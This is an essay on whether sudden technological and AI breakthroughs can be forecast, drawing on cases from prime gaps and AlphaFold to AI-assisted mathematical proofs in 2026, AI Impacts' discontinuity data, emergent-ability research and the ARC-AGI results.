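Specialists tried for years to prove that the primes have a level of distribution above ½. This level measures how large a divisor *q* can be with the primes still spread evenly, on average, among the possible remainders. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer in his late fifties at the University of New Hampshire who had published very little, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He had exceeded ½ by 1/584 for values of *q* that have only small prime factors, and had shown that this was enough. The journal accepted the paper in about five weeks. An open online collaboration cut the bound to 4,680 within months, and it was down to 246 by the following April.

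The experts' record here is hard to score. They correctly identified a missing piece eight years before Zhang supplied it, though nobody could have predicted that he would do it or when. But in November 2013 James Maynard, who had recently finished a doctorate, lowered the bound on gaps between primes to 600 by a method that did not need a level of distribution above ½, and Terence Tao independently found much the same method. The specialists had therefore been wrong to think that everything depended on one obstacle, since this method avoided it using only theorems from the 1960s.

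### Computer Go

Chess programs look many moves ahead and score the positions they reach. This works badly in Go, a board game with far more possible moves, in which even strong players struggle to explain why one position is better than another. In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to do the same at Go.

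Go programs were already improving before their sudden advance in 2015. In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced a method that judges a position by playing out many semi-random games from it, and programs climbed steadily through the amateur ranks. In March 2014 Coulom's own program beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When Wired asked him that spring how long it would take a program to win without the head start, Coulom said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one.

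Neural networks made the advance possible. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with a search like Coulom's. AI researchers and Go players could have seen signs of the advance beforehand. In December 2014 two teams published networks that predicted the moves of expert human players, one of them correctly 55% of the time, and both networks beat an older program without looking ahead. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January. Lee then studied the games and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but the program improved a great deal between October and their match in March.

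### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had accepted since the 1970s that the sequence of amino acids largely determines that shape, but calculating the shape from the sequence remained difficult. Since 1994 a contest, CASP, has tested prediction programs every two years on proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable with an experiment. On the hardest targets, which have no known relatives to base a prediction on, the best team's median score stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and in 2020 a redesigned version reached 87, with a median of 92 across all targets.

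This case has no famous bad forecast, but most people in the field seem to have expected the problem to remain unsolved for a long time. John Moult, who helped found the contest, said in 2020 that they had been stuck on it for nearly 50 years and had wondered whether they would ever solve it. There was also some progress that the flat scores did not show. When two parts of a folded chain touch, a mutation in one tends to go along with a mutation in the other, so a program can compare the same protein across thousands of species and guess which parts are neighbours. Around 2011 researchers learned to separate direct contacts from indirect ones, and sequencing machines supplied ever more species to compare. At the 2016 contest the accuracy of the best contact predictions jumped from 27% to 47%. This leading indicator was published two years before AlphaFold appeared, and specialists noticed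 it.

Researchers did not foresee the size of the jump in protein structure prediction. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, estimated after the 2018 contest that AlphaFold had delivered about two contests' worth of progress in one. It did considerably better still in 2020.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 came so fast that the cases are hard to separate. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the start of the run to May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and on 6 October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

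On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how evenly the primes are spread. It states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

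Between 1989 and 2020, mathematicians raised the share of zeros they could prove to be on the line only from about 41% to 41.6%. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2% after a non-mathematician on the staff told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's researchers did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Maynard went further, saying that, even being very optimistic, there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself.

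These judgements may well have been correct, but they concerned one approach, and Alpöge says the proof took another, starting from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method needs a function that vanishes many times over at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. By Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude's decisive suggestion was to imitate it with a very long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry information from one family of functions to another. Anyone who took the August statements to mean that the hypothesis was far from a proof was badly wrong.

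In March 2026, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Terence Tao* that mathematicians were fairly sure the problem needed a new type of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two existing types. In mid-October, 35 days before the announcement, he said it needed something beyond current AI and guessed "maybe 2050". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports the same view. But in December 2025 he had told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI systems would sweep through thousands of conjectures, and that some of those they solved might be quite high-profile. He forecast the general trend very well but missed the date of its best-known result by about 24 years.

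There had already been a public warning when he gave that date, because on 6 October OpenAI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This means the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but it doesn't show that they are on the critical line. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford called that result a "colossal shock" and the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking. Alpöge's own timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October.

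The invariant subspace problem is a similar case. It asks whether every bounded linear operator, a rule that moves the points of a space without stretching distances beyond a fixed factor, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The answer is yes in a space with finitely many dimensions. In Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, the question had been open since about the middle of the twentieth century. Per Enflo found a counterexample for a more general kind of space in the 1970s, and Charles Read found another in 1985. In 2023 Enflo, a leading expert on the problem, posted a draft paper arguing that the answer is always yes in Hilbert space.

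The answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert space is no. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), OpenAI posted a draft on 27 September that dealt with a weaker version of the question. Claude read the draft on 5 November and had a proof of the full result by 14 November. Anthropic published a five-page proof on 2 December, with a version for the Lean proof checker. Lean confirms the steps of a proof but not that the formal statement matches the original question, so Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof separately, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space rather than a more general kind of space (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

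Linear programming is the mathematics of finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies every nutrient. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can always do this efficiently, but the number of steps in his method grows with the number of digits in the data. Researchers then wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Stephen Smale put the question on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. OpenAI released an algorithm in the last week of November 2026, 47 years after Khachiyan's.

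A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture came with it. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two of its corners. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that researchers had been divided about whether it was true, so the disproof did not overturn a consensus. Only in February, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had proved that a short path exists in a related setting where the path may also cross the inside of the solid. An outsider could reasonably have taken that as support for the conjecture. Mathematicians had also worked on the problem in a polymath project, one of 16 such open collaborations that Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Huiberts writes that the result felt "inevitable"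 because the AI companies were working through every field and would eventually reach hers.

That remark describes what was missing better than theta lifts do. The rapid improvement of AI systems caused all three advances, so they are not three independent examples of sudden progress. It also produced surprises in related areas. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof of exactly how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many colleagues had been extremely confident of a different answer, and Aaronson had expected any proof of this kind to be about as hard as the most famous open problem in computer science. AI models had just disproved one of Russell Impagliazzo's hypotheses when he said, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), "I have no idea what research will be like next year."

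### Advances that experts expected and did not get

A list of successes makes sudden progress look normal, and fusion power is the usual counterexample. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that its ZETA machine was producing neutrons from fusion. The laboratory withdrew the claim that May. People tell this story much less often than the one about Fermi, whose ten per cent chance came true.

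Forecasts of fusion power have been unreliable even though the field has made fairly steady progress towards a measurable target. Physicists had a good leading indicator in the combination of temperature, density and confinement time that a reactor needs, and they improved it enormously over several decades. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 an American laser facility got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No power station yet runs on fusion. Budget shortfalls explain part of the delay, because American planners in 1976 made their dates conditional on funding that Congress never provided. Fusion's record shows that unreliable forecasts don't prove that a field advances in sudden steps.

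Research on superconductors, which carry current without resistance, advanced suddenly in the 1980s and then stalled again. The highest temperature at which any material superconducted rose from 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to 23 degrees in 1973. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a new class of superconductors in 1986, and by early 1987 the record was 93 degrees. Newspapers looked forward to materials that would work at room temperature, which is about 295 degrees. The record at ordinary pressure reached about 133 degrees in 1993 and then hardly moved for three decades, so a forecast extrapolated from 1987 would have been as wrong as one extrapolated from 1985.

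In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced the discovery of the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Finding the cause had seemed to be the missing step. There is still no licensed HIV vaccine, because the virus mutates too fast and attacks the immune cells a vaccine relies on, and nobody knew enough about this in 1984 to allow for it.

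### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known use of such histories is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published in October 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning of the dangers of advanced AI. It begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where a student was filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When two other people in the room had been told to ignore it, only 10% of students reported it. Yudkowsky argues that people can see the smoke but are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment.

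Yudkowsky then argues that nothing will do this job for AGI. Even people at the centre of a field, such as Wilbur Wright and Fermi, often think a technology is decades away when it is a few years off. He says this is because people judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with their current tools and knowledge, while the people who succeed will have better tools and know things others don't. He describes asking a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident would not happen within two years. After a silence, one of them named a test of language understanding. Within months there was an unexpected advance on it, though not enough to refute the prediction. Without claiming that AGI is near, Yudkowsky concludes that experts would be saying roughly the same things whether it was near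 or far, so it is a mistake to wait for them to agree before starting work on safety.

Yudkowsky's two cases support him less well than he thought. Wilbur Wright's pessimism lasted about a year. Fermi gave his ten per cent estimate shortly after the discovery of fission, and was running the experiments that would correct it within weeks. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later put nuclear power fifty years off, but he admitted he had lost the citation, so that remark should not count. In both cases the insiders knew a good deal by the last year. Tao's October guess is much better evidence for the argument than either case, since it came ten days after a public breakthrough on the same problem and five weeks before the end.

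Yudkowsky granted that signs exist, and that people recognise them mainly in hindsight. In all six cases there was something to see:

| Case | Clearest public sign | Time from sign to result |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Wilbur Wright's lecture on controlled gliding, June 1903 | 6 months |
| Chain reaction | News of uranium fission, January 1939 | nearly 4 years |
| Prime gaps | The near miss of 2005 | 8 years |
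| Go | Networks that guessed experts' moves, December 2014 | 10 months |
| Protein structure | Better contact predictions, 2016 | 2 to 4 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 2026 | 45 days |

The interval between sign and advance runs from six weeks to eight years, so even someone who had spotted every sign would have struggled to predict the year. The signs were also chosen in hindsight. The 67.2% result in August 2026 looked like a sign but, as far as anyone can tell, led to no advance. ZETA in 1958 and the new superconductors of 1987 looked like very good signs, but the advances did not come as expected.

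The most common reply to the essay is that AI has had the opposite problem. On 15 October 2017, a reader wrote on MetaFilter that AI had been ten years away for much longer than they had been alive. History supports this. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky can accept this, because if experts say "soon" when AGI is far off and "far" when it is soon, their forecasts are uninformative either way. But then the two anecdotes about pessimists are no reason to expect AGI early, though some readers plainly took them as one.

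Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, gave a different answer in 2020, which was to look for "canaries", like the birds that warned miners of gas. His canaries included safe self-driving cars and AI doctors, and he expected ample time between their arrival and that of human-level AI. A contributor to the forum thread *New article from Oren Etzioni* pointed out that this reassurance depends entirely on having ample time, and that other experts expect much less of it. The objection seems right, because miners knew from experience how long they had after a canary collapsed, and nobody has such experience with AGI.

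Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2021 that people often act on ambiguous dangers without an alarm, so the absence of one matters less than Yudkowsky supposed. A LessWrong reader of the essay suggested building an alarm that works under these conditions or finding a plan that doesn't need one.

After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, and he now thinks that warning has come. There was little sign of general alarm. Understanding AI presented both his interpretation and the opposite one, that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Some bettors did react quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the odds on a market about whether someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose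 from 5% to more than 50% in a week, which he considers an overreaction.

### Cases chosen by their success

Suppose experts think that each of a thousand stalled problems is decades from a solution, and researchers solve ten of them in the next five years. A historian who collects only those ten will find that the experts were wrong every time, even though they were right about the other 990. These numbers are invented, but real collections of such cases, including the six here, have the same bias because each case was chosen for its sudden end. The cases show that sudden advances happen and that experts close to the work can miss them, but they cannot show how often stalled fields advance suddenly, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

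The quotations are subject to the same selection. People remember what the New York Times said about flight, but not the enthusiasts of the 1890s who thought it was a few years off. Successful predictions can also be accidents, because when enough people guess, some will get the date right. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, the year of Szilard's idea. On 20 July 2026 somebody called Myk posted a comic story online in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on 21 November, the day the Lean organisations certified the proof. In later instalments of the story, the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, turns out to be a confusion.

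A fairer count needs a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. Counting each problem once for every year it stayed open gives about 156 problem-years and one solution, or roughly 0.6% per problem per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the other six would be solved in 2026 was about 4%, but at least two were. Superforecasters who gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of that year were well above the historical rate but still far too low.

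Even an accurate base rate fails when the conditions behind it change. For 25 years, the Clay problems were left to a few hundred specialists, most of whom reasonably chose to work on something else. In 2026, AI systems could try 650 ideas on these problems, fail with all of them and start again the same afternoon. A forecaster who had the list but knew nothing about AI would have estimated 4%, while one who had followed the results since May would have had good reason to give a much higher figure.

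## Measured trends: how often technology jumps ahead

Estimating how often progress jumps requires choosing technologies without regard to how they turned out, measuring their progress in numbers and counting the jumps. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys of AI researchers, came closest to doing this between 2015 and 2020, to learn how likely AI is to leap ahead on its way to human level. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers technologies from cotton gins to computer chess.

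### Turning a jump into years

The researchers picked a measurable quantity, such as the pounds of cotton a worker can clean of seeds in a day, and collected the record value at each date. For each new record, they judged how fast the record had been rising until then, usually treating the earlier growth as linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). They calculated how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, subtracted the years it actually took, and called the difference a discontinuity.

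Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the new record is a 95-year discontinuity. If the researchers had treated the earlier growth as exponential, at a third of a percent a year, they would have calculated a discontinuity of about 81 years.

AI Impacts counted only discontinuities of more than ten years, and called those of more than 100 years large. If the earlier records are few or scattered, an apparent jump may only mean that the researchers misjudged the trend. A researcher therefore judged in each case whether the new record had clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the discontinuities that passed this check "robust".

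How early a technological jump appears can depend greatly on the shape of the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against exponential growth in the size of British warships, it came about 400 years early. But the warships had grown along a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

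AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts no discontinuity when a record stands still for a century and then advances all at once by the amount expected over that century. A field can therefore advance in steps, as Hawkins says, and still be on schedule. Someone who extrapolated its average pace would overestimate progress for most of the century but be right at the end.

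### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large robust ones:

| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
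| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
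| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Temperature | 140 |

The figures look more precise than they are, and AI Impacts warns that its data probably contain many small errors. The superconductor's figure is easy to check, because the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and the new material raised it by nearly 60 degrees, equal to a little over 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

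AI Impacts found leaps like these in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, but describes that percentage as at best an upper limit on how often an arbitrary trend would jump. The selection favored trends with jumps, since the researchers started from about 90 suggestions, many from people answering an offer of a reward for examples of discontinuous progress, and also searched for images of graphs with abrupt shapes. However, they followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would bias the percentage downward.

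The rate per year is much lower, with trends having on average about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust discontinuity. Yet these rare events accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, so a forecaster who ignored them would usually be right but occasionally very wrong.

The number of discontinuities also depends heavily on what the researchers measured. Sixteen of the trends concerned a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* attributes many of the jumps in ship size and building height to people who had the means and the desire to build something bigger. The Great Eastern was too big for its trade and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was about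 one mile. The German army built it to frighten Parisians, and engineers might have managed something similar earlier if anybody had wanted it.

Jumps of this kind are poor evidence about AGI because thousands of people are trying hard to build it. Shipping lines competed for a famous title for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the speed record rose in small steps for about eighty years. Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor are better analogies for AGI because both depended on physics that nobody knew a few years earlier.

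Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the pace of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Forecasters who have just seen a jump should therefore take seriously the possibility that progress will stay fast. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and progress does not always stay fast after a jump, as the later stall in superconductors shows.

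### Chess and image recognition

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate, came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same time. The trend shows nothing unusual in 1997, when steady improvement carried IBM's Deep Blue past the best human player, Garry Kasparov, although the press treated his defeat as a turning point.

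The other case is AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 persuaded most researchers in computer vision to take up deep learning. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had to label photographs. Every team mislabelled at least 25% of them in 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress using the error rate itself, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. None of these figures deserves much confidence, because the earlier trend is based on only two contests.

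AlexNet changed the direction of a field without producing a discontinuity that AI Impacts would count. The ten-year threshold in AI Impacts' main counts suits pyramids and bridges, but it excludes jumps of six years. A jump of that size would cause a very large error in a forecast that puts AGI in the 2030s.

### Sempere's estimate from a ready-made list

In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology to avoid selecting for sudden advances, since the list's editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

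Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust, which leaves four out of 50, or 8%. He rounded this to about 10%. Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 for older technologies. He inferred that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives about 0.1% a year for an arbitrary technology. This matches AI Impacts' average, though some of AI Impacts' trends include thousands of years without a jump.

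The main weakness is that one person judged by impression what counted as big, and Sempere suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would see too many. Critics also pointed out that the list mixes broad categories such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it may well include a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. His guess of one third also roughly matches the findings of AI Impacts, which had studied eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust.

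A more basic objection applies to AI Impacts as well. One critic argued that anyone who searches enough archives can find some quantity that rose smoothly before a famous breakthrough. By that standard even a pandemic is continuous, because the number of cases follows a smooth curve. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. That seems right for preparing for AGI, but a smooth curve is still useful for predicting when AGI will arrive if somebody can see the curve in time.

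For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point. He put the yearly chance at perhaps 2%, assuming one will happen. Together these imply a little over a 5% chance within ten years. He admitted that he had not derived the adjustment for AI in a principled way.

### Jumps caused by crossing a limit

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a large jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could not fly far enough, so for sixteen years they became faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in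 about 16 hours, all that improvement entered the record at once. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the best liner, a jump that AI Impacts scores as 351 years of progress.

The physics of the intercontinental missile made a leap of this kind unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover the roughly 1,600 miles of the shortest Atlantic crossing, it must launch at about five kilometres a second, which carries it forward at about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' series before 1957 crossed at 288 knots. Unless aeroplanes had first become more than twenty times faster, the first missile able to cross the ocean would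 beat them by a huge margin.

The Soviet R-7 missile flew in August 1957, probably at around 10,000 knots. In *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, AI Impacts estimates a discontinuity of about 500 years and is confident that it was at least 100. For the jump to be less than 100 years, the missile's forward speed would have had to be below 2,314 knots, and it would then have come down within 300 kilometres.

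Grace points out that someone watching the right trend could plausibly have forecast this. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 200 miles in 1944, which by the same formula means a forward speed of about 2,400 knots. That was more than eight times the speed of the best transatlantic aeroplane of the following year, but the rocket could not cross the Atlantic. A forecaster who plotted the range of rockets could have estimated when they would be able to cross, and predicted that the speed record would leap in the same year.

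Fermi could make a similar forecast for the chain reaction because he measured *k* as it approached 1. Both forecasts depended on knowing which quantity to follow and what value it had to reach. People knew the width of the Atlantic, but nobody knows the corresponding number for AGI.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest earlier language model had 17 billion. GPT-3's error in predicting text was about what one would have expected from measurements on smaller models, but performance on particular tasks seemed to improve much less smoothly as models grew.

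*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, defined as those that small models lack and larger ones have. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its makers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

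If a score stays at zero as models grow, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate and cannot tell whether the ability will arrive with the next model or never. Wei and colleagues concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring methods cause most of the apparent sudden jumps in ability. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. When *p* is 50%, only 3% of whole answers are correct. At 70% the figure is 17%, at 90% it is 59% and at 99% it is 95%. Accuracy on each digit can therefore improve steadily while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the jump,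 because a model that is right once in 200 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the scores of GPT-3 models rose sharply with model size when only exact answers counted. The same answers showed a smooth rise when nearly right ones earned partial credit. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

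Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were already becoming less wrong before their scores moved. But they noted that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which scores would rise, and that sudden jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully explained away emergence.

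In practice, users also care whether the whole answer is correct, and one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. HLMI is similarly all-or-nothing. A system that manages 95% of tasks does not qualify, so HLMI could seem to arrive suddenly after very steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters a better quantity to watch, but they don't show that the leap in usefulness is imaginary.

Later work mostly takes a middle position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of score, or the mixing of several tasks in one test, partly explains many of the reported jumps, and that some jumps are real. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which scores rose sharply even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation and questions about the periodic table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example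 of models becoming much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step, an improvement that no graph of model size would have revealed.

Forecasters can now predict models' average performance fairly well, but they predict individual abilities rather badly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites Owen's 2024 finding that computing power predicted models' combined score on BIG-Bench but not their scores on individual tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes evidence that an ability often appears once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level. The error could then give early warning of an ability, but only if researchers find the level for that ability before models reach it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further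 training after the main training run can change a model's scores substantially, even when the computing power used for the main run stays the same.

The most encouraging result comes from small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts, made in advance, of when an ability will appear during training, based on a pattern inside the network known to form before the ability does. The paper says the method doesn't yet extend to the largest models, because researchers know of no such precursor for most of the abilities that worry them, and because a company usually trains a model of that size only once, so it has no similar runs for comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make jumps in ability easier to forecast.

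### The leap on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within the test's computing budget, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

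By AI Impacts' method, this was a very large jump. Language models had gained five points in about four years, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, a gain of nearly 71 points would have taken about 57 years, but it took less than one. The jump would not count as robust, because two earlier scores are barely enough to establish a trend.

o3's jump looks smaller when measured against the specialised programs that people wrote for the puzzles. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By November 2024 the best entry solved 55.5%. That is a gain of nearly eight points a year, and at that pace o3's 75.7% was only about two and a half years early. The comparison is rough, since the contest programs faced a different set of hidden puzzles and had much less computing power.

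All-or-nothing scoring could also have exaggerated the leap. If errors were independent, a model that gets each cell right 97% of the time would complete about 5% of 100-cell grids perfectly, and one that gets each cell right 99.5% of the time would complete about 61%. In practice, errors are not independent, because a solver that has the wrong rule will get many cells wrong together. Partial scores could also mislead, because in many puzzles a model can get most cells right by copying the input grid, without any understanding.

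The amount of computing a system spent on each puzzle was a better signal. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for every puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles and a somewhat smaller share of a hidden set, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly. In September OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier model trained to reason before answering, scored 21%. OpenAI published a graph at the time in which o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily each time the computing it used to think was multiplied.

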